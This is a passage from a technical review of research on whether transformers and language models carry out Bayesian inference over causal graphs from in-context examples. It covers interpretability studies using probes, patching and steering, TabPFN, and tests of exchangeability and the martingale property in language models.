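Removing the edge from B to D has a smaller effect on the loss, since the old graph still allows for the true table. The old graph divides the examples among four rows when two would be enough, which at 100 examples adds about 0.02 nats to the loss, compared with 0.01 for two rows. Flipping B in the query is a more sensitive test. Graph-based counting with the old graph would compare two rows of about 25 examples each, and its answer would typically shift by about 0.11 through chance alone. The answer of a predictor that accounted for the missing edge would hardly change.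 For a network trained on a single graph, the Bayes predictor would show the same shift, and only training on changing graphs would reward the network for ignoring B.

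## Looking inside the network

Even if a network passes every test on changed data, it may still be unclear how it computes its answers. Feder and Urbanke's transformers, for example, might represent a posterior or might only apply a formula to counts. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers examine a network's weights and activations, then alter them to see how the output changes.

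### The traces each rule would leave

The two-layer construction shows how a network could implement graph-based counting. In the running example, D's parents are A and B, and C comes before D but is not one of its parents.

When D is the target, the value of C should disappear early in the network, because the construction deletes it before comparing any records. If C is gone from both the query and the examples, the network cannot match on it. But C may remain even if the network doesn't use it, since skip connections carry each layer's input past the layer unchanged.

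Attention should also depend on which parents match. In the construction, each matching parent multiplies an example's weight by e^s, where s is the sharpness constant, while a match on C has no effect. One can therefore regress the logarithm of the attention weight on indicators for matches on A, B and C. The three coefficients, in that order, are s, s and 0 for graph-based counting, s, s and s for full-table counting, and all zero for the marginal predictor.

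Finally, altering the stored value of A in the query should change the output, while altering that of C should not. Only this last trace directly shows which values the network uses.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small model trained to predict some quantity from a network's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may never use it. For instance, the query's value of C is part of the input, so a probe can read it from an early layer of a network whose output doesn't depend on C, or even from a network with random weights. A powerful probe can also compute a quantity that the network never computed.

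Several studies have looked for causal graphs inside TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* (2025) trained a decoder to recover these graphs from the model's frozen representations and found the information mostly in the middle layers. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (2026) measured attention from the target to each group of features. From about layer 4, high attention was a reliable sign of a direct parent. At layer 1 of the regression model, the pattern was reversed, and a parent got more attention than a non-parent in only 18.5% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. These measurements don't establish that predictions depend on the graph, because a parent is often a good predictor, and a network that attended to whatever predicts best could show much the same pattern.

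Failed probes are also hard to interpret. In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026), probes for a function's coefficients worked within one fit of the model but failed across fits. The model apparently encodes the same coefficient differently for different datasets, so a probe trained across datasets would miss information that the model does encode.

An intervention changes a network's activations to test their effect on the output. Ablation sets a component's output to zero, patching replaces it with the value from a run on another input, and steering adds a chosen vector. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) argue in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* for using ablation and patching together. Ablation may remove an effect only because it disrupts the network, while patching a component may shift the output even if other components would preserve the effect without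 it.

One test used a language model with 410 million parameters and prompts that contained 200 copies of the symbols B and C in varying proportions. Raising the number of Bs from 50 to 150 changed the model's preference between two answer words. When all the Bs came first, ablating a single attention head removed 91% of that change, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layer, and patching the head reproduced the change almost exactly. When the Bs came last, ablating 12 heads removed only 66%. Patching heads chosen for one order sometimes gave worse results on another order than no patch, so interventions need to be tested on inputs that weren't used to choose the components. Steering has similar problems. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), ablation and patching identified heads that matter for particular computations, but steering directions did not transfer to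 new samples.

### Inferring the parent from the context

The networks of Cao and colleagues can store a fixed graph and must estimate new tables in every context. Wei and colleagues reversed this in their main experiments, where a single transition rule π holds for all the data and the graph changes from context to context. A context consists of L sequences that share a graph, followed by a new sequence to predict. Each token after the first has exactly one parent, chosen at random from the tokens before it.

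The network can store π in its weights, but it has to infer the parents from the L sequences. For the token at position h, Bayes' rule gives

P(parent is j | context) = exp(S_j) / Σ_i exp(S_i),

where S_j is the sum of log π(token h | token j) over the L sequences and i runs over all earlier positions. This is a softmax of the sums S_j, so an attention layer can compute it if its scores equal those sums.

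For example, suppose that each token is 0 or 1 and copies its parent with probability 0.8. In ten sequences, the token at position 3 agrees with position 1 seven times and with position 2 six times. The extra agreement multiplies the odds in favor of position 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so position 1 is the parent with probability 0.8. If the new sequence has a 1 at position 1 and a 0 at position 2, Bayesian model averaging predicts a 1 at position 3 with probability 0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.68.

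#### The construction

Wei and colleagues prove that two layers can compute this posterior. The first layer has one head per context sequence. For every position in the new sequence, each head copies the token at the same position in its context sequence, so each position holds a record of its past values. The second layer compares the records of two positions using a matrix that contains log π, and summing over all the copies gives S_j. The softmax then makes the attention weights equal to the posterior if the copying is sharp enough.

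The output differs slightly from the Bayesian average because the readout stores log probabilities and passes their weighted average through another softmax. In the example, this gives 0.70 instead of 0.68. The difference disappears once there are enough sequences to identify the parent. The theorem therefore guarantees the correct posterior for any L, but the correct prediction only as L grows.

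#### What the trained networks learned

In one experiment, Wei and colleagues trained a network with ten first-layer heads on contexts of ten sequences, each ten tokens long. The network's second-layer attention visibly picked out the true parents. They measured how closely it did so by the average negative logarithm of the attention on the true parent, which was 0.95 for the network and 0.35 for the exact posterior. These values correspond to typical attention weights of 39% and 71%, so the network was well short of exact averaging. Three of its first-layer heads had not learned to copy, which may explain part of the gap, because evidence from some sequences would not have reached the second layer.

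The match was closer when the researchers fixed the first layer to the construction and trained only the rest of the network. These networks stayed near the exact posterior even when given numbers of sequences they had not trained on, and those trained on fewer sequences came closest. Cao and colleagues found the opposite for short contexts. Training on fewer sequences probably helped here because it leaves several parents plausible, so the loss depends on weighting each of them correctly. With many sequences, almost any sufficiently sharp comparison selects the same parent. The fixed first layer also means the network doesn't have to learn copying, which may be hard to learn from short contexts.

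The weights provide more direct evidence than the attention maps. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change the output of a softmax, so Wei and colleagues removed such shifts before comparing the trained matrix with log π. The error was 0.028 when the output matrix was fixed and 0.137 when it was trained too. The second network also had only half as many updates, so training the output matrix may not fully explain the larger error. A close match in scale is some evidence that the network averages over parents rather than just picking the best one, because a matrix equal to twice log π would turn odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1.

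In this simplified network, the output depends only on the tokens the second layer attends to, so the attention map is part of the mechanism by design. Wei and colleagues saw similar maps in standard transformers, where information can also reach the output by other routes. They did not intervene on those networks to check which route they rely on.

#### Where the result stops

The network never has to find two variables that matter only together, because every token has one parent. It also never has to estimate a table from the context, because π is the same everywhere.

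The exact match also fails for continuous data. Wei and colleagues studied vectors where each is a rotated, shrunken copy of its parent plus Gaussian noise. The correct score for a candidate parent includes the candidate's squared length, but the second layer can only compute products between the candidate and the target. They proved that no weights of the assumed form reproduce the posterior for all such data. The measure of parent selection was 0.44 for the trained attention and close to 0 for exact averaging. The trained attention did about as well as exact averaging with about 20 examples, but a clear gap remained with few examples.

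### Selecting a lag

*Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025), which came before the paper on partial matches, gave transformers a smaller choice. Each symbol depends on the one k steps back, and this lag k stays the same throughout a sequence. The network must infer the lag from a known set, such as 1, 2 and 3. The transition probabilities are the same in every sequence, so the weights can store them. The best possible predictor is again Bayesian model averaging, this time over lags.

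The paper constructs a three-layer circuit for this task:

1. At each position, attention looks back by every possible lag. It weights each earlier symbol by the probability of the transition from that symbol to the current one, normalized so that the weights for all lags add up to one.
2. Several heads collect these normalized probabilities from the whole sequence, keeping the lags separate.
3. Attention compares the averages for the different lags and copies the symbol at the lag with the highest average. The readout then applies the transition probabilities to the copied symbol.

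This circuit adds up normalized probabilities, whereas a log-likelihood adds up log probabilities. D'Angelo and colleagues point out that the circuit computes neither a likelihood nor a Bayesian average. With two lags and the copying rule from the previous example, both scores depend only on how often each lag predicted correctly when the other did not, so both select the same lag. In general they can disagree, because a single almost impossible transition can rule out a lag under the likelihood but lowers the circuit's sum by at most one. D'Angelo and colleagues prove for two lags, and for some other special cases, that no wrong lag has a higher expected score than the right one, and they offer numerical evidence for the general case. When the right lag has the highest expected score, the circuit's choice converges to the maximum-likelihood choice as the sequence grows.

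The circuit is also far too confident in short sequences. If one lag leads by one correct prediction after four comparisons, the posterior odds are 4 to 1, but with the sharpness that D'Angelo and colleagues set, the circuit's odds are more than three million to 1. If the two lags then point to different symbols, the circuit gives the leading lag's symbol a probability of 0.80, while the Bayesian average gives it 0.68. This difference raises the circuit's expected loss by 0.04 nats.

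Trained three-layer transformers performed as well as the construction on sequences of 128 symbols. Their attention maps in the first and third layers were nearly identical to the constructed ones, and they also concentrated on a single lag. The second layer had a similar diagonal pattern but differed in detail. With only one head in that layer, trained networks did better than the one-head construction, so they must combine the evidence more efficiently, though the researchers could not interpret how. With two possible lags and short sequences, the trained networks came closer to the Bayesian average than to maximum likelihood. These results support the circuit's overall structure more than the exact calculations in the construction.

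Two-layer networks without feed-forward parts failed at this task, although Wei and colleagues state that a modified version of their two-layer construction can solve it. Both can be true because the construction needs a separate head for each piece of evidence, probably dozens for a long sequence, and D'Angelo and colleagues tried at most three per layer.

### Weighing evidence about a hidden cause

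Mohammadpour and Franke went further by using interventions. In their task, both the graph and the probabilities stay fixed. They studied 45 small networks, each with two layers and one attention head per layer. The parent and its two children appear in random order, and a child matches its parent with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the set of symbols.

The networks only partly extended the rule to the withheld cases, which require inferring the parent from both children. They correctly predicted that the missing symbol was the parent. When both children were evidence for the same value, the networks also favored that value, but too weakly. Two agreeing children should give double the log-odds that one child gives, and the networks' log-odds were lower than that.

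#### How the networks count to two

In each network, only one of the two attention layers affects the prediction. Its attention pattern depends on position, not content, and it roughly averages the symbols seen so far. One coordinate of this average is positive when the evidence favors "yes" for the parent, negative when it favors "no", and zero when the children have different values. The coordinate does not accumulate evidence, though, because two "yes" children give the same average as one.

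The counting happens later, in the final normalization step, which divides the activation vector by its size. Each symbol's vector encodes its value and its identity, meaning which of the three variables it belongs to. The three identity parts add up to zero, so the average of any two is minus half of the third. After two children, the identity part is smaller than after one, so the whole vector shrinks, and dividing by its size amplifies the evidence. If the identity part made up the entire vector and the three parts were equally long, the amplification would be exactly the doubling that Bayes' rule requires.

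This also explains the errors on the withheld cases. The vector's squared size shrank only 67% as much there as it did for the other symbol sets, so the amplification was too weak. Mohammadpour and Franke traced the shortfall to many small misalignments between components rather than to any single component.

#### Changing the belief

The researchers patched activations from one run into another to find out where the networks carry the evidence. Patching the inactive attention layer had almost no effect. Patching the skip connection around the active attention layer recovered 47% of the difference between the two runs, and the active layer itself accounted for the rest.

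They then steered the networks by adding multiples of one unit of belief along the coordinate. After one child, each unit shifted the log-odds of the parent slightly less than the evidence from one child would. After two children, the shift was larger by about the factor the normalization step predicts.

The prediction for the other child provides a stricter test. If the parent is "yes" with probability P and a child matches its parent with probability p, the unseen child is "yes" with probability Q, where

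2Q − 1 = (2p − 1)(2P − 1).

For p = 0.8, raising P from 0.5 to 0.8 should raise Q from 0.5 to 0.68. The networks' predictions followed this relation over the whole range of steering, most closely for the strongest dependency. Many vectors could make a "yes" parent more likely just by feeding into that output, so a vector that also moves the other child's prediction by the right amount is much better evidence that the networks use a shared belief about the parent. Mohammadpour and Franke argue that a network must have a belief that a probe can read before it can be called Bayesian, but they treat this intervention as the actual test.

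The mechanism may not work far beyond this task, because the normalization only has to distinguish one child from two. A network that estimates a table must distinguish many possible counts of matching records.

### What the studies exclude

| Study | Stored in the weights | Inferred from the context | Internal evidence from trained networks | Shortcuts excluded | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
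| Cao and colleagues | Graph | Tables | None; the paper proves a possible mechanism | None by internal evidence | Whether training finds the mechanism |
| Wei and colleagues | Transition rule | Parent of each token | Attention maps and a close match in the weights | Treating all earlier tokens alike; using one fixed parent | Whether standard transformers use the same route |
| D'Angelo and colleagues | Transition rule | Lag | Attention maps in three layers | Using one fixed lag | How the second layer combines evidence |
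| Mohammadpour and Franke | Graph and probabilities | Value of the parent | Patching and steering | Treating the children as unrelated; memorizing every combination | Whether the mechanism handles more evidence |

Only the last study shows by intervention that trained networks use the quantity it identified. Wei and colleagues come close to showing this in their simplified network, where the weights are hard to explain any other way. But in all three studies with internal evidence, the weights can store the probabilities, so the networks never have to count outcomes in the context. These studies therefore cannot show whether a network that estimates new tables uses graph-based counting, full-table counting or a softer method.

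### Opening up the Bayesian-network transformers

Cao and colleagues did not examine the internals of their transformers. The best place to start is their one-layer network, which did about as well as the larger ones. It has a single attention step, so no information can pass between records before the query attends to them. The regression of log attention on matches applies directly to each of its eight heads. For variable 3 of the general graph, the regression has to include all three earlier variables at once, because the non-parent influences one of the parents and matches on the two tend to occur together.

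#### Altering one stored outcome

Attention weights can still mislead if later steps cancel what a head contributes. It is more reliable to change the stored outcome of one record and measure how far the prediction moves. The table shows how much the predicted probability that D = 1 drops when one record's outcome changes from 1 to 0. It covers the same five predictors and 40-record context as earlier, with the query A = 1, B = 0, C = 1.

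| Altered record matches the query on | Graph-based counting | Full-table counting | Bayes predictor | Soft matching | Marginal predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| A and B only | 0.100 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| One parent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| Neither parent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.025 |

Each of the five rules produces a different pattern. The Bayes predictor's estimate changes much less than that of graph-based counting because the table entry almost certainly lies between 0.7 and 0.85, whatever the outcome of one record. The size of the drop therefore reveals the prior, and the pattern across records shows which variables the network matches on. This also works in the six-layer networks, where a record may influence the prediction through several attention steps.

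#### Patching the query

One can find where a network uses a parent by flipping A in the query, rerunning the network on the same context, and patching the resulting activation for A into the original run, one layer at a time. Under graph-based counting, the prediction should fall from 0.80 to 0.20 if the patch comes before the layer that compares records, and stay the same if it comes after. The same patch for C should have no effect at any layer under graph-based counting, but under full-table counting it would lower the prediction from 1.00 to 0.60.

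This requires knowing which part of the activation stores A. A probe can suggest a direction, and random directions of the same size serve as a control. The experimenter should then ablate and patch the heads that appear to match on A, do the same to random heads from the same layer for comparison, and repeat the test on new tables and other context lengths.

#### Looking for a count

A further test separates Bayesian estimation from maximum likelihood. The Bayes predictor gives D = 1 a probability of 0.655 after one matching record with that outcome and 0.80 after ten, while the maximum-likelihood estimate, which is the observed frequency, is 1.0 in both cases. A network that makes Bayesian predictions must therefore represent the number of matches as well as the frequency, which a network that only averages outcomes doesn't need to do. The number of matches may be reflected in the share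 of attention that the query column pays to itself, since this share should shrink as matches accumulate. If patching the share from a ten-match context into a one-match context raised the prediction from about 0.655 towards 0.80, the network would be using the count as Bayes' rule requires.

#### Diagnosing the short-context networks

The same measurements could explain why the networks trained on 5 or 10 examples did badly on variable 3. If the attention coefficient for one parent is zero and patching that parent's value has no effect, the network never learned to use that parent. If both coefficients are positive but small, the network matches on the right variables too softly, and longer training may be enough to sharpen the matching. If the coefficients are large at the training length but shrink in longer contexts, the change in length causes the problem.

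## Large language models and real data

The training distribution of a large language model is unknown, unlike that of the small networks, so nobody can compute the Bayes predictor. A model whose answers differ from a particular Bayesian reference may still be doing Bayesian inference with a different prior.

Variable names make it harder to tell what a language model infers from the records in its prompt. If one column is headed "smoker" and another "lung disease", the model can predict one from the other without processing any records. Its answer then combines the counts in the prompt with what it learned about smoking from its training text. Xie and colleagues propose that a model infers a hidden concept from its prompt. If so, names should affect its predictions because they are evidence about the concept.

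Researchers can still compare a language model's accuracy on real records with that of other methods given the same records. They can also check whether its predictions meet conditions that probabilistic inference must satisfy under any prior, or put artificial records with meaningless names into a prompt.

### Predicting income from census records

Cao and colleagues applied their method to US census data from the American Community Survey, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from attributes such as education, marital status and working hours. They treated each combination of state and year as one context, and assumed that all contexts share a graph but have different probabilities. They trained on 245 contexts, from forty-nine states over five years, and tested on California's five years. The model was a six-layer transformer, trained for 40,000 updates with 200 records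 per context and tested with 5 to 600 records per context.

Accuracy on California rose with the number of records in the context, although the weights stayed fixed. The transformer therefore gets useful information from the context, but possibly much less than a conditional probability table. It could store one national rule that links attributes to income and use the context only to adjust for how common high incomes are in California, which more records would also improve. Shuffling the incomes among the records would test this, because it keeps the overall rate but destroys every link to the attributes. If accuracy stayed the same, the transformer would be using only the rate from the context.

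Another possibility is that the network learned which training states California resembles and recalled their probabilities. With 40,000 updates and 245 contexts, each combination of state and year came up at least 160 times on average, compared with fewer than three times for each set of tables in the general-graph experiment.

Cao and colleagues compared the transformer only with a small feed-forward network trained from scratch on the same 5 to 600 records. That network had no access to data from the other states, so better performance by the transformer in short contexts would be consistent with almost any explanation. A model trained on the pooled records of the other 49 states and then left unchanged would be a stronger baseline, because the transformer could beat it only by using information from the Californian records.

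The baselines included neither counting rule. Graph-based counting needs a graph, and nobody knows the true one for these data, though an experimenter could estimate one from the training states. Full-table counting would be a weak baseline because it needs too many records. Even after Cao and colleagues merged categories, education has nine values, and household relationship and working hours have five each. Those three attributes alone have 225 combinations, so a context of 600 records has fewer than three per combination on average. Naive Bayes needs far fewer records, so it is the baseline most worth adding.

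### Estimating frequencies in a prompt

*Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (Pournemat, Rezaei and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on artificial distributions whose variables and values are named with letters. A typical prompt describes 60 samples of three variables, X, Y and Z, and lists how often each of the 12 possible combinations of values occurred. The model must estimate either the joint probability of every combination or the distribution of one variable given another. In one prompt, Z is E in 24 samples. X is A in 15 of these (5 + 10) and B in the other 9 (6 + 3), so the estimated probability that X is A when Z is E is 15/24, or 0.625.

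The distributions had 12, 27, 36 or 54 combinations, with five times as many samples. The table gives the average total variation distance from the correct frequencies.

| Model | Joint, 54 combinations | Conditional, 12 combinations | Conditional, 54 combinations | Conditional, 54, after one worked example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.089 | 0.198 | 0.082 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.006 | 0.077 | 0.177 | 0.041 |
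| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0004 | 0.009 | 0.084 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.084 | 0.003 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.0003 |

Conditional estimates were harder for every model at the largest size. A joint estimate takes one division per combination, while a conditional one can require finding and adding up 27 of the 54 counts. For a variable with two values, an error of 0.198 would turn 0.625 into 0.43 or 0.82. One worked example nearly removed the error for the three largest models, so they could do the arithmetic once the prompt showed the procedure.

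These prompts supplied counts. When Pournemat and colleagues instead listed the raw samples and asked for the most common combination, GPT-4.1-mini was 87% accurate with 12 combinations but only 28% accurate with 54. With a code interpreter, its accuracy was at least 97% at every size. Replacing the letter labels with fruits, car brands or other categories sharply changed Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy but hardly affected GPT-4.1-mini's.

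The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the error rates are weak evidence about current ones. Even with better models, the test could not show whether a model can work out which variables matter, because each question specifies the variable to condition on and asks for the observed frequency. The test would also count any smoothing towards a prior as an error.

### Conditions that hold for every prior

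When records are independent draws from one unknown distribution, their order carries no information. A Bayesian predictor that assumes such data must give every ordering of a sequence the same probability, a property called exchangeability. Shuffling the examples therefore does not change its predictions.

A related condition, the martingale property, concerns data that the model generates itself. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates it with a drug trial of 100 patients in which the results of 50 are known. A model can predict the result of patient 51 directly, or it can first generate results for the other patients whose results are unknown and then predict patient 51. Because the generated results contain no new information about the drug, the two predictions must agree when averaged over many runs.

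Under the add-one rule, the average prediction after generating a case equals the prediction before it. After three successes in four cases, the rule gives success a probability of 4/6. If it generates a success, its next prediction is 5/7, and if it generates a failure, 4/7. The average, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is (2/3) · (5/7) + (1/3) · (4/7) = 2/3. A rule that always reports the value halfway between the add-one estimate and 0.5 lacks this property. It starts at 0.583 and averages 0.577 after one generated case, so on average its predictions move slowly towards 0.5 as it generates more cases.

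Passing these tests does not show which variables a model uses. A predictor that always answers 0.5 passes them. The add-one versions of graph-based counting, full-table counting and the marginal predictor also pass, because each is the Bayes predictor for some graph.

Failing these tests isn't conclusive either. Order often matters in natural text, and a Bayesian predictor whose prior allows for change over time would rightly give recent examples more weight. A failure rules out only Bayesian prediction that assumes order is irrelevant, which is the assumption that suits records from a Bayesian network.

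#### Violations in language models

Falck and colleagues tested six models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4. Given 50 yes/no observations in the prompt, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference while generating 25 more. Violations were more frequent when the models generated 100. One experiment amounted to a Bayesian network with two variables, in which the probability of a disease was 0.7 in patients with a symptom and 0.3 in those without it. In this experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated from the reference. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

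They also point out that small failures add up over long runs. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from the rule at each step, it has a 22% chance of departing at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. They therefore relied mainly on short runs.

More recent models also drift, at least at first. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all earlier answers left in the prompt. In their main example, the average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. On a commonsense benchmark, however, Llama's long-run answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when it answered directly. Starting the sequence with five direct answers brought accuracy back to 78%. Kim and colleagues stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient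 for Bayesian inference.

Pournemat and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1-mini for long lists of random samples, and found that the frequencies were closer to the target than those of a real random generator. Successive samples were also correlated. When researchers recover a model's implied beliefs from its continuations, lists that are too even would make the model look more certain than its predictions warrant.

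#### What order dependence costs

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, attribute this order sensitivity to positional encodings, which mark each token's place in the input. The first version, from July 2025, argued that transformers violate the martingale property on any single ordering but come close to Bayesian prediction on average over orderings. However, its formal statement of the property requires a prediction to stay the same when a new observation arrives, which no predictor that learns from data can satisfy. For example, the add-one rule's predicted probability of success rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success.

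A revised version drops this approach, accepts that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors for exchangeable data, and measures how much the difference increases log loss. The Bayesian reference adds one half to each count. For yes/no sequences, the order-averaged predictions of Qwen2.5 7B diverged from this reference by 0.011 bits after 4 examples and by 0.002 bits after 256. They diverged from maximum likelihood by 0.145 bits after 4 examples, even though Chlon and colleagues had adjusted all the predictors to avoid probabilities of zero. After 256 examples, the model's predictions were equally close to maximum likelihood and the Bayesian reference.

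Short contexts therefore make it possible to distinguish Bayesian prediction from maximum likelihood in this language model, as they do in small networks. The exact prior is harder to identify, because the add-one rule's predictions were never more than 0.02 bits further from the model's than the reference's were.

Two experiments support the explanation that positional encodings cause the variation due to order. Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers within each example in Qwen2.5 7B without changing its weights. The variation fell by a factor of 21, while the model's loss rose by 0.02 nats. They also trained small transformers without positional encodings, and order had no effect on these models beyond rounding error. Cao and colleagues' grids don't encode the order of the records, so their transformers would pass an order test regardless of the rule the models had learned.

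In the revised paper, Chlon and colleagues also intervened on the activations of Qwen2.5 7B, where they found directions that carry the counts of a yes/no sequence. Patching these from one prompt into another reproduced 85% to 88% of the difference between the outputs, while random directions of the same size had almost no effect. The model therefore uses counts when it predicts. These counts concern a single variable, so the experiment can't show whether the model would count separately for each combination of parent values.

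This work answers only part of the earlier criticism. It shows that order dependence can be a minor problem when the examples are supplied to the model, but the violations that Falck and colleagues reported grew as models continued from their own output.

#### Comparisons with a known coin

Coin flips allow a direct comparison with Bayesian inference, as long as the prior matters little. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that models broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most deviations come from badly calibrated priors. *BayesBench* (2026) reports less favorable results. It gives models 100 flips one at a time and compares their estimates with the add-one rule. Estimates from smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those from larger models often moved too close to 0 or 1.

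A prior can hardly explain overconfidence that persists after so many flips. After 75 heads in 100, the add-one rule gives 0.745, and most other reasonable priors would give nearly the same. The wording of the prompt might explain it. The prompt is to predict the next flip, so the best single guess is always "heads". A very high probability for "heads" could reflect confidence in that guess rather than a bad estimate of the coin's bias.

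### Transformers pretrained on simulated tables

TabPFN and similar transformers for tabular data fall between small laboratory networks and language models. According to *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), they are trained to approximate the Bayes predictor for a distribution of tables that their designers choose. The original TabPFN used tables from simulated causal models and from neural networks with random weights. The training distribution is therefore known, but the exact Bayes predictor cannot be computed in practice because it would have to average over every graph and function the simulator can produce.

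Training of this kind should discourage both crude rules. Columns depend on one another in tables from causal models, so treating them as unrelated reduces accuracy. Later versions also trained on tables with uninformative columns, where a rule that matched on every column would waste examples.

The architecture is also suited to handling parents that matter only jointly. *MultiModalPFN* (2026) describes blocks in which the columns within a row attend to one another before rows attend to one another. A row's representation could therefore encode whether A and B differ before the network compares it with other rows.

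These are reasons to expect a tabular transformer to use dependencies, but there is less direct evidence that it does. *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* recovered graphs from the model, but these may not influence its predictions. *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference in Context?* (Reuter, Rudner and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on simulated data to produce samples of a statistical model's hidden quantities, such as regression coefficients. The samples were very similar to those from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a standard and much slower method. Some of the tasks were factor models, in which hidden causes make the observed variables depend on each other. This shows that transformers can learn such inference when trained directly to do it, whereas TabPFN is trained only to make predictions.

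A direct test would compare a tabular transformer with the counting rules and naive Bayes on small discrete networks. If the simulator rarely produces dependencies like that of D on A and B, even the Bayes predictor for those tables would need many examples before relying on one. A transformer's failure to use the dependency could therefore reflect either a cautious prior or an inability to use two parents. Adding the milder table, in which each parent is somewhat informative on its own, would help to distinguish these explanations.

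### A test for a current language model

The A, B, C, D example can be put in a prompt for any model with available next-token probabilities. Each record becomes one line, with new invented words for the variables and their values in every context. A coin toss for each context decides whether D tends to be 1 when A and B differ or when they agree. Using several hundred contexts at each length, each in several random orders, would average out the effects of wording and order.

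A language model has to infer the graph from the records, whereas the small networks could store a fixed graph in their weights. The fair reference for a language model is therefore Bayesian model averaging over the eight possible parent sets of D. Longer contexts matter more here because short ones give weak evidence about the graph. If 20 records match the true table exactly and cover the four combinations of A and B equally, Bayes' rule favors A and B as parents over no parents by only about 5 to 1. With 40 such records, the odds are 94 to 1. A prediction close to 0.5 after 20 records may therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty about the graph instead of an independence shortcut. Testing contexts of 10, 20, 40, 100 and 400 records would show whether predictions move away from 0.5 as Bayesian averaging does.

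In a second version, one sentence in the prompt states that D depends only on A and B, so the reference is now the add-one rule with the true graph. If the model's predictions move towards this reference, especially in short contexts, the model can use a stated dependency without having to infer it from the examples.

For each query, the experimenter rescales the probabilities of D's two values to add up to one and records how much probability went to other words. The experimenter then measures how far the model's prediction is from each rival's, including a rule for each single parent. Flipping A and then C in the query gives a further check, as in the small networks. The experimenter could also give the same records, as plain columns of zeros and ones, to a tabular transformer such as the one in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

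Models should be tested separately with and without written reasoning or code. A model that writes a short program can apply any of these rules exactly, so runs that allow this would show which rule it selects. Only runs that require an immediate answer test what the network computes from the examples by itself.

A last comparison measures the influence of variable names by renaming C "smoker" and D "lung disease" while keeping the records the same. C has no effect on D in these data, so if flipping C changes the prediction under these names but not under invented ones, the change comes from knowledge the model learned in training. Under Bayes' rule, this effect should shrink as the number of records grows.
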